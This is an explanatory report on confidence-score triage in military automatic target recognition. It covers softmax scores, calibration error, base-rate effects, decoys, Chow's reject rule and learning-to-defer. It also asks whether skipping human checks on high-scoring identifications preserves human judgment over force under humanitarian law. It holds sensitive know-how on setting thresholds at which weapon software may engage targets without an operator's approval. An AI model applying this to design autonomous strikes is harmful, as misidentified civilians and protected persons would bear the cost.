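# Confidence-Threshold Triage in Automatic Target Recognition and the Requirement of Human Judgment over Force

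## How target recognition software and operators share the work

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in sensor data, such as drone, satellite or radar images, and assigns them to target classes such as "tank" or "truck". It gives each identification a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Modern sensors collect far more imagery than people can look at, and operators could save time by reviewing only the low-scoring identifications and accepting the rest without review. Whether armed forces may do this depends partly on rules. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and governments have argued for years in UN talks over a comparable international standard.

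### From detection to attack

A typical ATR system works in two stages. A prescreener scans the image for anything that stands out from the background, and a classifier then discards false alarms and sorts what remains. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) sets out the levels of sorting that US Army laboratories used, from coarse to fine. Detection separates an object from background and noise. Classification determines whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels. Recognition determines whether a tracked vehicle is a tank, an armoured personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun, and identification determines the exact model.

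These words mean different things in different programs. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a program in which a person on foot counted as "identified" once the software determined that he was carrying a large weapon rather than lumber or a farm tool. For most of the debate about human control, an identification can be defined more loosely as whatever label the software gives to an object it has detected.

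That label comes early in a longer procedure. US forces describe the handling of targets that appear during an operation as a cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, sets out the parts of the "target" step in order. First, a person or program matches the target with a suitable weapon and effect. The second part is a check for friendly forces, aircraft and civilians who might be in the way. Finally, an officer weighs the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and decides whether to authorise the attack.

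The software's share of this cycle has grown, at least in proposals. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, saw uses for ATR in finding, fixing and tracking targets, in guiding a weapon on its final approach and perhaps in assessing the damage. The study gave ATR no direct role in the "target" step, which it treated as strictly a human decision. In 2022, Lowrance and colleagues proposed that software also choose the weapon and estimate the risk to bystanders, leaving only the authorisation to people.

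Most systems called automatic target recognition (ATR) are really aided systems, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*. In aided target recognition, the software marks an object and a person confirms the label, which leaves that person free to take on other work or more images. Strictly automatic recognition has no person confirming the label. The Army laboratories' example was a missile that finds its own target after launch, where the image may never appear on any screen.

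Poor software performance was one reason for keeping a human operator. Dougherty reported tests on radar images in which algorithms set to find 90% of the targets also labelled half of the non-targets as targets. They mislabelled 90% of the non-targets that were the size of a military vehicle. These results explain why the study concluded that ATR was not yet ready for fully autonomous weapon release, but they are two decades old and are no guide to current software.

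Some limits on the human check come from the equipment. The software and the operator often receive different data. In the textbook's example, the ATR gets 14-bit images at 120 frames a second while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30, so the operator may be checking the software's result with less information than the software had.

### The score and the deferral threshold

Suppose a drone's camera watches a road and the software sorts each vehicle into one of three classes. For one vehicle, it computes scores of 0.80 for tank, 0.15 for truck and 0.05 for armoured personnel carrier. The scores add up to 1, and the system reports the highest one as "tank, 0.80". It reports the next vehicle as "tank, 0.97".

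The deferral threshold is the score below which an identification goes to an operator. With a threshold of 0.90, the vehicle scored 0.80 becomes a referral, a case for a person to review, and the vehicle scored 0.97 passes unchecked. Both would pass at a threshold of 0.75, and both would go to the operator at 0.98. Lowrance and colleagues explain that a threshold set too high overwhelms analysts with cases, while one set too low lets mislabelled objects and false alarms through to the next step.

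Civilian engineers already use confidence thresholds to decide which results a person should review. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a tool that decides whether a detected gap beside the road is a parking space. Its "low confidence switch" is normally set at 0.7, so a detection scored 78% for "parking" keeps its label, while anything under 70% is flagged with a recommendation that a test engineer review it. Users can adjust the setting to favour accuracy or speed. The military version works the same way, but its errors have very different consequences.

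An ATR system also has a detection threshold, separate from the deferral threshold, that determines which objects the software reports at all. The software does not identify an object that falls below the detection threshold, so it never refers that object to the operator, even when the operator's queue is short. According to Lowrance and colleagues, the only remedy for targets missed this way is for analysts to spot-check raw imagery without cues from the software.

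False identifications that score above the threshold are more dangerous for bystanders. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank and scores it 0.97, the tractor passes as easily as a real tank would. How well the threshold screens out such errors therefore depends on calibration, which is how closely scores match the frequency of correct identifications. Calling an ATR score "confidence" does not show that it is calibrated, and the textbook describes that use of the word as colloquial.

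### Four arrangements

A military that has such software can divide the work between it and its operators in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | High-scoring identification | Low-scoring identification | Who decides on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checking | A person checks it | A person checks it | A person authorises each strike |
| Identification triage | It passes without a check | An operator checks it | A person authorises each strike |
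| Engagement triage | It leads to an attack without a person's approval of that target | An operator approves or rejects it | The software for high scores, the operator for referrals |
| Attack with human veto | The system attacks unless a person stops it | The same; the score makes no difference to the person's role | The software, subject to the veto |

Military writers often classify such systems by where the human stands in relation to "the loop". According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), an engagement with a human in the loop goes ahead only if the person actively authorises it, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person aborts it. Full checking and identification triage keep a human in the loop at the point of attack, and the veto arrangement puts the human on the loop. Engagement triage fits neither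 description because a human is in the loop for the doubtful targets and outside it for the rest. When engaging those other targets, the weapon fits the US directive's description, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), of a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The borders can also move while a system is running. If nobody answers a referral in time, a timeout rule must determine whether the system holds fire, drops the case or attacks. However the designers describe the system, if the rule is to attack, the operator has only a veto.

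The argument for triage is that checking every detection takes too long. Lowrance and colleagues imagine satellites sweeping the area around an enemy base and software turning the images into thousands of possible targets within seconds. If an analyst must look at each one, a queue forms, and mobile targets can leave or open fire before the analyst reaches them. Their design, the most fully worked-out one published for identification triage, uses a controller that considers the software's confidence in each detection and the risk tolerance that the commander sets on a dial. Nine if-then rules turn these two inputs into a maximum, moderate or minimum level of human involvement. At the maximum, a person verifies the output of every step. At the moderate level, a person steps in only where the identification or the risk estimate misses a strict threshold. At the minimum, the software does everything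 except the authorisation.

Even in this design, no single threshold score flips the outcome, because the rules blend into one another. A confidence of 66 out of 100 counts half as "moderate" and half as "high". The paper reports no trial of the controller and lists experiments with it as future work.

Identification triage and engagement triage raise different questions, though they are easy to confuse because both can use the same score and cut-off. Under identification triage, an officer still authorises every strike, so the question is what the officer bases that decision on. The officer has a label, a score, a recommended weapon and a risk estimate, all of which may come from software, but nobody has looked at the image and agreed that it shows a tank.

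Lowrance and colleagues accept skipping the earlier check because they treat the authorising officer as a failsafe. This works only if the officer has the time and evidence to catch a wrong label. If the officer goes back to the image for every target, the queue forms again at the approval step; otherwise, the officer is relying on the score. Lowrance and colleagues foresee a backlog at this step and propose spreading the authority to approve strikes across more officers and levels of command. That would ease the backlog but would not by itself give the officers better evidence.

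Engagement triage has no such officer for high-scoring targets. Human judgment has to come from earlier decisions about which target classes the software may look for, in what area and for how long, and what the confidence threshold is. The dispute is about whether a decision made in advance for a whole class of cases can count as judgment over a particular attack.

### What is in use

There is very little public evidence that any fielded weapon attacks solely because a match passes a confidence threshold. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes a drone whose match with enemy hardware is strong enough to trip an "engagement threshold", but the scene is imagined. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in combat use and states that a human operator makes the final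 decision on selecting and engaging a target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that such systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets on their own. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* says that humans still make all attack decisions, but it cites a CSIS report for this, so it adds little independent support.

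None of this proves that such weapons are absent. A ministry has reasons to describe its weapons as under human control, and "typically" leaves room for exceptions. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that systems that fight with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so outsiders can hardly check afterwards how an attack came about. Software settings are even harder for outsiders to check.

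There is better evidence that unchecked identifications reach decision-makers. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven, a system that finds objects in imagery and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). The agency also circulates some intelligence products that no person has handled. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that these products are labeled to inform commanders of this, and that the label distinguishes between machine analysis of the image and machine distribution of the result. This resembles the first half of identification triage, but the article mentions no confidence threshold. The agency's director also said that in targeting a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs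 to double check".

The best-known use of scores in targeting is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Fortune (2024) relayed claims by unnamed intelligence officers that it rated almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100 and that people with high ratings became potential targets. Fortune could not verify their account. Lavender is not ATR in the sense used here, because it rated people by their characteristics and did not label objects in images. It was also not an autonomous weapon. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes such systems as ranking tools and says officers approved individual strikes after about 20 seconds. If these accounts are right, officers formally checked every target, but Fortune's sources said the check mostly confirmed that the target was a man.

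### The legal rules and the question they leave

The same rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, apply to an attack under any of the four arrangements. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

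A confidence score informs only part of the judgment required before an attack. A score of 0.97 for "tank" is some evidence that the target is military, which matters for distinction, but it doesn't show who lives in the house next to the tank. Anyone using a scheme that skips checks must also explain why those checks were not feasible.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN talks, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little, if any, judgment over the use of force. The delegation added that automation can also put human judgment into effect. Supporters of triage can cite both points, since an operator with fewer cases has more time to think about each. But a scheme that saves much time must let most identifications through without anyone examining them. This leaves open whether human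 attention to the doubtful cases amounts to human judgment over the use of force.

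## What a confidence score measures and what it leaves out

Identification triage and engagement triage both use a high score as a reason to skip a human check. That makes sense only if high-scoring identifications are nearly always right, and the way software computes a score does not guarantee this.

### How the software computes a score

A modern classifier is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled example images. For each class it computes a raw output, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the raw outputs into scores by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For the vehicle in the earlier example, raw outputs of 2.77 for tank, 1.10 for truck and 0 for armoured personnel carrier become 16, 3 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 20, gives the scores 0.80, 0.15 and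 0.05.

These scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, whatever the raw outputs are. If the network doubled every raw output for the same image, "tank" would still come first, but its score would rise from 0.80 to 0.96. Training tends to widen the gaps between outputs in a similar way, because this reduces the penalty that training minimises even after the network labels all its training images correctly. The top score then climbs towards 1 without any gain in accuracy on new images.

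For systems that also locate the object, Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, describe the score as confidence both that the object is a relevant target and that it sits inside the box the software draws around it. To test whether the score also predicts hits, they took five groups of detections from drone imagery, with average scores from 0.32 to 1.0, and simulated a gun turret aiming at the centre of each box. Higher scores went with a higher probability of a hit at every range from 500 to 3,000 metres. The link was weak beyond 2,000 metres because the probability of a hit fell below 10% and errors in the projectile's flight mattered more than errors in the box.

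The targets were stationary, and the comparison rests on five group averages. It also concerns aim, not whether the target was identified correctly. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, a well-placed box makes a hit on the tractor more likely.

In 2003, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States argued in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* that image analysts need a reliability estimate with every identification, and that developers had generally overlooked this need. They proposed a method for evaluating confidence in an identification and in the competing hypotheses about the target. They also showed that ATR systems that seem similar can differ fundamentally in whether they can identify targets with high confidence.

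### Measuring and correcting calibration

Engineers check calibration by running the software on images whose true labels they know. They sort the identifications into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) defines as a weighted average of these gaps:

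ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of identifications, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right, and confₘ is their average score. An ECE of 0.05 means that scores miss the true frequency by five percentage points on average. Some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. According to *Socrates Loss* (2026), the largest gap often matters more than the average in high-stakes uses, but a bin with very few identifications can distort the maximum.

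Neither number is quite what a triage scheme needs. Imagine two systems that each make 1,000 identifications, with a deferral threshold of 0.90.

| | Right among 800 scored about 0.97 | Right among 200 scored about 0.60 | ECE | Maximum error | Wrong labels that pass unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 776 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 24 |
| System B | 726 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 74 |

System B lets three times as many wrong labels past the threshold as system A, even though the two have the same ECE and A has a much higher maximum error. A's miscalibrated scores are all low, so those cases go to an operator anyway. A military choosing between the two systems should ask for the accuracy above the threshold as a separate figure.

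Triage also requires errors to score lower than correct answers, which calibration does not ensure. A system that gave every identification a score of 0.90 and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to refer. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) measured both properties in software that classifies the sentiment of texts. Depending on the dataset, a randomly chosen error scored lower than a randomly chosen correct answer between 66% and 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The same test can be used on systems that classify radar or infrared images, although these figures do not apply to them.

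Calibration also holds only for a particular grouping of cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a calibrated score as the average probability of the label within the case's group. Suppose identifications scored 0.90 are right 97% of the time in open country and 69% of the time in towns. If three quarters of the test images show open country, the overall rate is 90% and the system passes its test, even though nearly one in three identifications with that score is wrong in towns.

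The most common correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images held back from training. A temperature of 2 would turn the tank's 0.80 into 0.59. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction never changes the predicted label.

Temperature scaling helps unevenly on radar images. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) trained three networks on MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of military ground vehicles, and tested them on images from other viewing angles. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the worst-calibrated network only from 0.183 to 0.169, left another almost unchanged at 0.034, and raised that of the best-calibrated network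 from 0.011 to 0.021. The best-calibrated network had labelled every held-back image correctly, so the fitting procedure kept lowering the temperature, to about 0.03, which made the scores more extreme.

Even that network, before correction, had one bin in which score and accuracy differed by 0.66. The worst-calibrated network was right on only 76% of the test images, although its accuracy on the training and held-back images was close to perfect. A developer who had only those two accuracy figures would have had no warning. Lee and Kim's method, which estimates the error in the score from the network's internal layers, halved this network's ECE to 0.085, which still left the scores more than eight points off on average.

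Calibration can also get worse while accuracy holds steady. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examined software that finds people in infrared drone images, where the average person fills 0.09% of the picture. When the training images kept the original thermal pairing of person and background, calibration error rose by 0.023 for people who had little contrast with their surroundings. Detection accuracy did not fall, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the change. One correction method judged each detection by how much its box overlapped the true one. At every level of contrast, it left the scores worse calibrated than they were without correction.

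### When targets become rare

A perfectly calibrated score can still mislead when the mix of objects changes. Bayes' theorem explains why. The probability that an object is a target depends on prevalence, the share of observed objects that really are targets, and on the strength of the evidence in the image. The likelihood ratio measures that strength: it is how many times more often such an image comes from a target than from something else. In terms of odds:

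odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

Suppose engineers calibrated the software on images, half of which showed targets. The prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing an image, are 1 to 1. A score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. Now suppose operators use the same software in an area where only 5% of the objects are targets. The prior odds there are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 19 gives odds of 1 to 1, so an object that scores 0.95 has a 0.50 probability of being a target.

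A count of vehicles shows the same result. Suppose 19% of targets and 1% of other objects receive a score of about 0.95. In a place with 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, 950 targets and 50 other objects get that score, so 95% of these identifications are right. In a place with 500 targets and 9,500 other objects, 95 of each get it, so only half of the identifications are right, even though the screen still shows 0.95.

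At a prevalence of 1%, the same score would mean a probability of only 0.16. Where 5% of objects are targets, a true probability of 0.95 would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361, which the unadjusted software would report as a score of 0.997. When targets are more common than in the test images, the score is too low.

Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the score with the same arithmetic, but in a war people have to estimate it. Prevalence falls when a drone moves from the front line to a town, when the enemy withdraws or hides its vehicles, and when earlier strikes have destroyed many of them. A deferral threshold that worked at the start of a campaign can therefore let through a growing share of errors even if the software hasn't changed.

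### Other causes of confident error

The prevalence calculation assumes that targets and other objects look the way they did in the calibration images. They often look different, and recent work on radar images shows that a network can then fail badly.

One reason is that networks learn whatever separates the classes in their training images, which may not be the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out. (SAR is synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes.) Using only a thin frame of background, the network identified the right vehicle type 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types. Researchers had reported this weakness of MSTAR as early as 2004. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger set of radar images, also concluded that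 results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved.

Shaya then used the newer dataset, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, to measure how a change of scene affects accuracy. A network trained on two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on held-back images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory site, an urban area and woodland. Cutting away the background raised this to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors. A larger model, pre-trained by other researchers on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, at 16.8%.

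Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya also tested the kind of gap found in real target libraries, where most vehicles have training images at the current angle but a few do not. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network mislabelled 89.5% of the images of vehicles without training images at that angle as vehicles that had them. It identified the vehicles without such images correctly only 9% of the time, but the others 69% of the time, so a user could easily have thought it competent at that angle.

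Shaya calls these confident misidentifications but reports only the labels, not the scores, so the number of errors that would have passed a threshold of 0.90 is unknown. The proposed remedy uses the viewing angle, which is available to the system, instead of the score. The system can refer any image whose angle is far from that of the nearest training image of a candidate vehicle.

Direct evidence that scores become too high in unfamiliar conditions comes from neighbouring fields. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared its own method for classifying each pixel of combined optical and radar images with other methods, and found that the others were over-confident in cloudy regions. For ordinary photographs with mild damage such as blur, fog and noise, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports an average ECE of 15.7%, which ordinary temperature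 scaling lowered only to 13.9%. The paper's own method lowered it to 3.4%. Better corrections are possible, but a result on photographs is weak support for trusting them on radar images of a battlefield.

Softmax causes a separate problem with objects that belong to no known class. It compares the raw outputs only with one another, so their overall level cancels out. Outputs of 7, 3 and 3 give the leading class a score of 0.96, and so do outputs of −3, −7 and −7. A tractor that barely resembles a tank can still score 0.96 for "tank" if it resembles a truck and a personnel carrier even less. Open-set recognition software has an extra label for such objects. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes the task as one in which a system trained on K classes must also recognise and reject objects from an "unknown" class, K + 1, of which it has seen no examples.

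A second program could in principle detect unfamiliar images and refer them whatever their confidence score. US Navy and Air Force researchers and a contractor tested one such detector in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025). They trained networks on simulated radar images with added noise. The detector compared the network's internal representation of each new image with those of the training images, and flagged the new image if it was too far from them. The researchers set the detector to flag about 1% of images that resembled the training images.

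The detector flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise, but it did much worse with radar images. In the four networks that the researchers examined closely, it flagged 48% to 92% of simulated images without the added noise, although the networks labelled at least 91% of these correctly. The networks mislabelled 8% to 24% of the real radar images that the detector accepted as familiar and a larger share, 22% to 48%, of those it flagged, so the flag carried some information. Used for triage, however, the detector would have sent operators many images that the software labelled correctly and let through a good number that it mislabelled. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector is not a good proxy for accuracy.

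Enemies can also cause confident errors on purpose. A score measures how closely an image resembles the training examples of a class, and a decoy is built to produce that resemblance. If a decoy looks exactly like a tank to the sensor, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 and no score can separate them. The probability that such an object is a tank depends only on the ratio of decoys to tanks. With one decoy for every tank, it is 0.50, whether the score is 0.90 or 0.99. An enemy can also disguise military vehicles as civilian ones, which lowers their scores and gives the other side a reason to suspect real civilian vehicles. Calibration tests offer little protection because they measure how often the software was right before the enemy changed its methods.

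### Three questions behind one number

All these errors concern whether the object belongs to class X. An attack also requires someone to decide whether the object is a lawful target now, and whether attacking it would be proportionate. These questions are easy to confuse because in ATR a "target" is any object of a class that the software looks for, while in law it is something that armed forces may attack.

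Suppose the software correctly labels a vehicle "military truck" with a score of 0.99. In the morning the truck carried ammunition to the front. Now it is taking wounded soldiers to a field hospital, on the same road and under the same canvas cover, and the software gives it the same score. International humanitarian law protects fighters whose wounds have put them out of action and vehicles assigned exclusively to medical transport. Whether this truck is a lawful target depends on its assignment, who is aboard, and whether it still carries ammunition or armed troops, but the software doesn't use any of these facts to calculate its score.

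More accurate software would still not identify which military trucks are carrying wounded people. If a calibrated system scores 100 vehicles at 0.99 for "military truck", about one will be something else. If ten of the actual military trucks are carrying wounded people, all ten pass the threshold. A perfect classifier would exclude the mislabelled vehicle but still pass those ten, because their label is correct.

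Developers could add a class for ambulances or train the software to find the red cross emblem. That would help with marked vehicles, but this truck is unmarked. Footage of soldiers loading stretchers would be better evidence, if someone had seen it and linked it to the truck. The law has rules for cases of doubt, but a score of 0.99 gives nobody a reason to doubt.

Proportionality depends on who is near the vehicle, the weapon, the time of day and how important the cargo is to the enemy. A score for "military truck" measures none of this. The separate risk estimate in the design by Lowrance and colleagues covers part of this. But the score and the commander's risk setting together determine how much people check, and neither would change if wounded people climbed aboard the truck.

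Triage can keep the case from reaching a person who might know better. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed systems that give each case either to software or to a human. They proved that the rule for dividing the cases must be accurate enough to identify which cases each handles better. When the human has information that the system cannot observe, the rule will probably keep making mistakes that more training data cannot remove. An analyst who has just read that the enemy is evacuating its wounded by truck would examine this case with care, but its score of 0.99 keeps it out of the analyst's queue.

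## How the deferral threshold is chosen

A score of 0.99 keeps the truck out of the analyst's queue only because someone set the deferral threshold at 0.99 or lower. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed rules for choosing this threshold, which differ in the consequences they include and in whether they allow for the operator's mistakes.

### Chow's rule

The usual starting point is a rule that Chow (1970) derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern recognition systems that can decline to label a case. Declining more cases leaves fewer errors among the rest, but someone else has to deal with the declined cases.

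Set the cost of a wrong label at 1, the cost of a right label at 0 and the cost of a referral at c. If the leading class has probability p, accepting the label has an expected cost of 1 − p, while a referral costs c whatever the image shows. The system should therefore refer the case when

p < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the cut-off at 0.8. The system accepts the label whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so an error in the score matters only if it moves a case across the cut-off.

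When there are two possible answers, "target" and "not a target", the rule produces two cut-offs. With c = 0.2, the system accepts an object as a target if the estimated probability that it is one is above 0.8, dismisses it if the probability is below 0.2, and refers it to the operator otherwise. The operator therefore doesn't review dismissed objects either.

Because an error costs 1, c is the ratio of the cost of an operator's attention to the cost of a wrong identification. If one wrong identification is as bad as 1,000 referrals, c is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.999. The ratio can vary from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), where x is the case. A mistake about a vehicle is worse beside a school than in a desert, so c is smaller near the school and the threshold should be higher.

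Some organisations cannot or will not put a number on how bad each kind of error is. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses alternatives that fix either an error rate or the share of cases the software handles. A unit whose analysts can check only 100 of every 1,000 identifications is in effect fixing the share. It refers the 100 identifications with the lowest scores, so the threshold falls at the hundredth-lowest score. That threshold depends on staffing and does not reflect how bad a wrong attack would be.

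Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, as any neural network's are. One remedy is to give each class its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports advantages for this approach on multisensor remote-sensing images. For example, if the software overrates "tank" but scores "truck" about right, a higher threshold for tanks stops the extra errors without deferring more truck labels.

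### Weighing harm against benefit

In its basic form, Chow's rule counts all wrong labels alike. Calling a T-72 tank a T-90 costs 1, and so does calling a tractor a tank. A cost-weighted rule uses the consequences of the attack instead. Let H be the harm of a wrong attack, B the benefit of a right one, and p the probability that the identification is right. The expected value of attacking is pB − (1 − p)H, and the value of holding fire is zero. The software may act alone only if

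p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong attack does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, H = 99B and the threshold is 0.99. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.90, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.999. A commander who sets the threshold for engagement triage at 0.90 has therefore accepted, perhaps without noticing, that a wrong attack is no more than nine times as bad as a right one is good.

The formula doesn't determine how many destroyed tanks are worth a civilian's life. It also requires the actual probability that an object in the area of operations is a target, which can differ from the classifier's score. In the earlier example, where only 5% of objects were targets, a true probability of 0.99 corresponds to a score of about 0.9995.

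The formula compares attacking with holding fire and leaves the operator out. Suppose a referral costs k in operator time and the operator is always right. The referral is then worth pB − k, because the operator approves the true targets and stops the false ones. Attacking without the operator beats this only if (1 − p)H is less than k, which means

p > 1 − k/H

This is Chow's rule with c = k/H. The threshold no longer depends on B, because true targets are attacked either way. If H = 99B and the referral penalty k is B/10, the threshold rises from 0.99 to about 0.999. H/(H + B) is therefore the minimum confidence for an attack without an operator, and the threshold should be higher wherever a good operator is available and k is small.

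Under identification triage, the authorising officer can still reject a wrong label. If the officer catches half of the wrong labels, the expected harm of passing one is H/2, and the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.98, which justifies fewer referrals. But an officer who relies on the score will catch almost none of the high-scoring errors, so the threshold should then stay at 0.99.

### A worked example

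This example uses invented numbers to show how a threshold affects errors. The software declares 1,000 targets, 54 of them wrongly. The deferral threshold is 0.9, and the operator catches three in four of the errors referred for review. The example ignores true targets that the operator wrongly rejects. The fractions in the table are averages.

| Score | Declared targets | Wrong | Seen by the operator? | Errors caught | Errors left |
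|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 900 | 18 | No | 0 | 18 |
| Middle | 70 | 21 | Yes | 15.75 | 5.25 |
| Lowest | 30 | 15 | Yes | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| All | 1,000 | 54 | 100 of 1,000 | 27 | 27 |

Triage halves the errors, from 54 to 27, while the operator reviews only a tenth of the cases. If the operator had checked 100 cases picked at random, they would have caught about four errors. Using the scores to choose cases catches nearly seven times as many errors for the same number of reviews, which is the best argument for the scheme.

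Of the 27 remaining errors, 18 were in cases the operator never saw, so even a flawless operator could only reduce the total to 18. To reduce it further, the military needs better software or a higher threshold. Raising the threshold means the operator must review more cases for each additional error caught. The operator catches an error in about one of every three cases in the lowest-confidence group, compared with about one in 67 in the highest.

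Whether those 67 checks are worth it depends on H. If H = 99B and the software attacks all 900 high-scoring targets without an operator's check, the 882 correct attacks bring a benefit of 882B and the 18 wrong ones do 1,782B of harm. The attacks therefore do more harm than good, even though 98% of the labels are right. Benefit and harm would be equal at H = 49B. With H still at 99B, if an operator checked all 900 targets and caught three in four errors, the net benefit would be 436.5B, not counting the operator's time.

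A threshold of 0.9 is therefore too low for anyone who puts the ratio at 99. Some forms of engagement triage may still be acceptable, because some of the 900 may have a probability above 0.99 and pass the test on their own.

The example also overstates the operator's accuracy, because a real operator would reject some of the 64 true targets among the 100 referrals. There is also no reason to expect the same catch rate at every score. A decoy that the software scores at 0.97 may also fool a person, and operators' accuracy can change with the mix of cases they receive.

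### Comparing the software with the operator

With a constant c, Chow's rule treats the operator as equally useful on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case where all errors are equally costly. The system should refer when

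highest class probability ≤ probability that the operator is right

Both probabilities are specific to the image. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is the special case in which the operator's expected loss is the same for every image. Their example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a plain threshold sends those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should classify them itself.

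The two kinds of rule can disagree in both directions, as two invented vehicles show.

| Vehicle | Software's chance of being right | Operator's chance of being right | Plain threshold of 0.90 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape under camouflage netting | 0.70 | 0.55 | Refer | Leave to the software |
| Pick-up in a town the operator knows well | 0.93 | 0.98 | Pass | Refer |

The pick-up shows the advantage of learning to defer, because a plain threshold would have wasted the operator's local knowledge. The shape under the netting is more worrying, because the software is more likely than the operator to identify it correctly, yet a 0.70 chance of being right is far too low for an attack if H = 99B. Learning to defer assumes that either the software or the human must decide each case, while a military can also hold fire. An engagement triage scheme that used it would have to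 add the cost-weighted test, so that the software acts alone only when it is more likely than the operator to be right and its chance of being right is high enough to pass that test.

The rule also ignores the operator's time unless it includes a penalty for each referral, which Mozannar and Sontag allow for. In the worked example, review raises the share of correct decisions from 98% to 99.5% in the top group, from 70% to 92.5% in the middle group and from 50% to 87.5% in the lowest. Because the operator does better in every group, the rule would refer all 1,000 cases without a penalty. If each group's average held for all its members, any penalty between 0.015 and 0.225 of an error would make the rule refer the same 100 cases as the threshold of 0.9.

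To apply the rule, developers need a model of the operator. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the usual class outputs. They train the network on cases labelled with both the true class and the expert's answer, and training raises the "defer" output on cases the expert got right. The classifier can then specialise. In their example, a simple model cannot separate the classes in two groups of cases at once, so if the expert is perfect on one group, the model should concentrate on the other.

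*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses fraud detection to illustrate a drawback of specialising. A model that has specialised is useless on the cases it normally defers, so the system fails on them whenever the analysts are unavailable. In a weapon system, the same problem would arise if the timeout rule let the software decide referrals that nobody answers in time, because the classifier's training would have neglected such cases.

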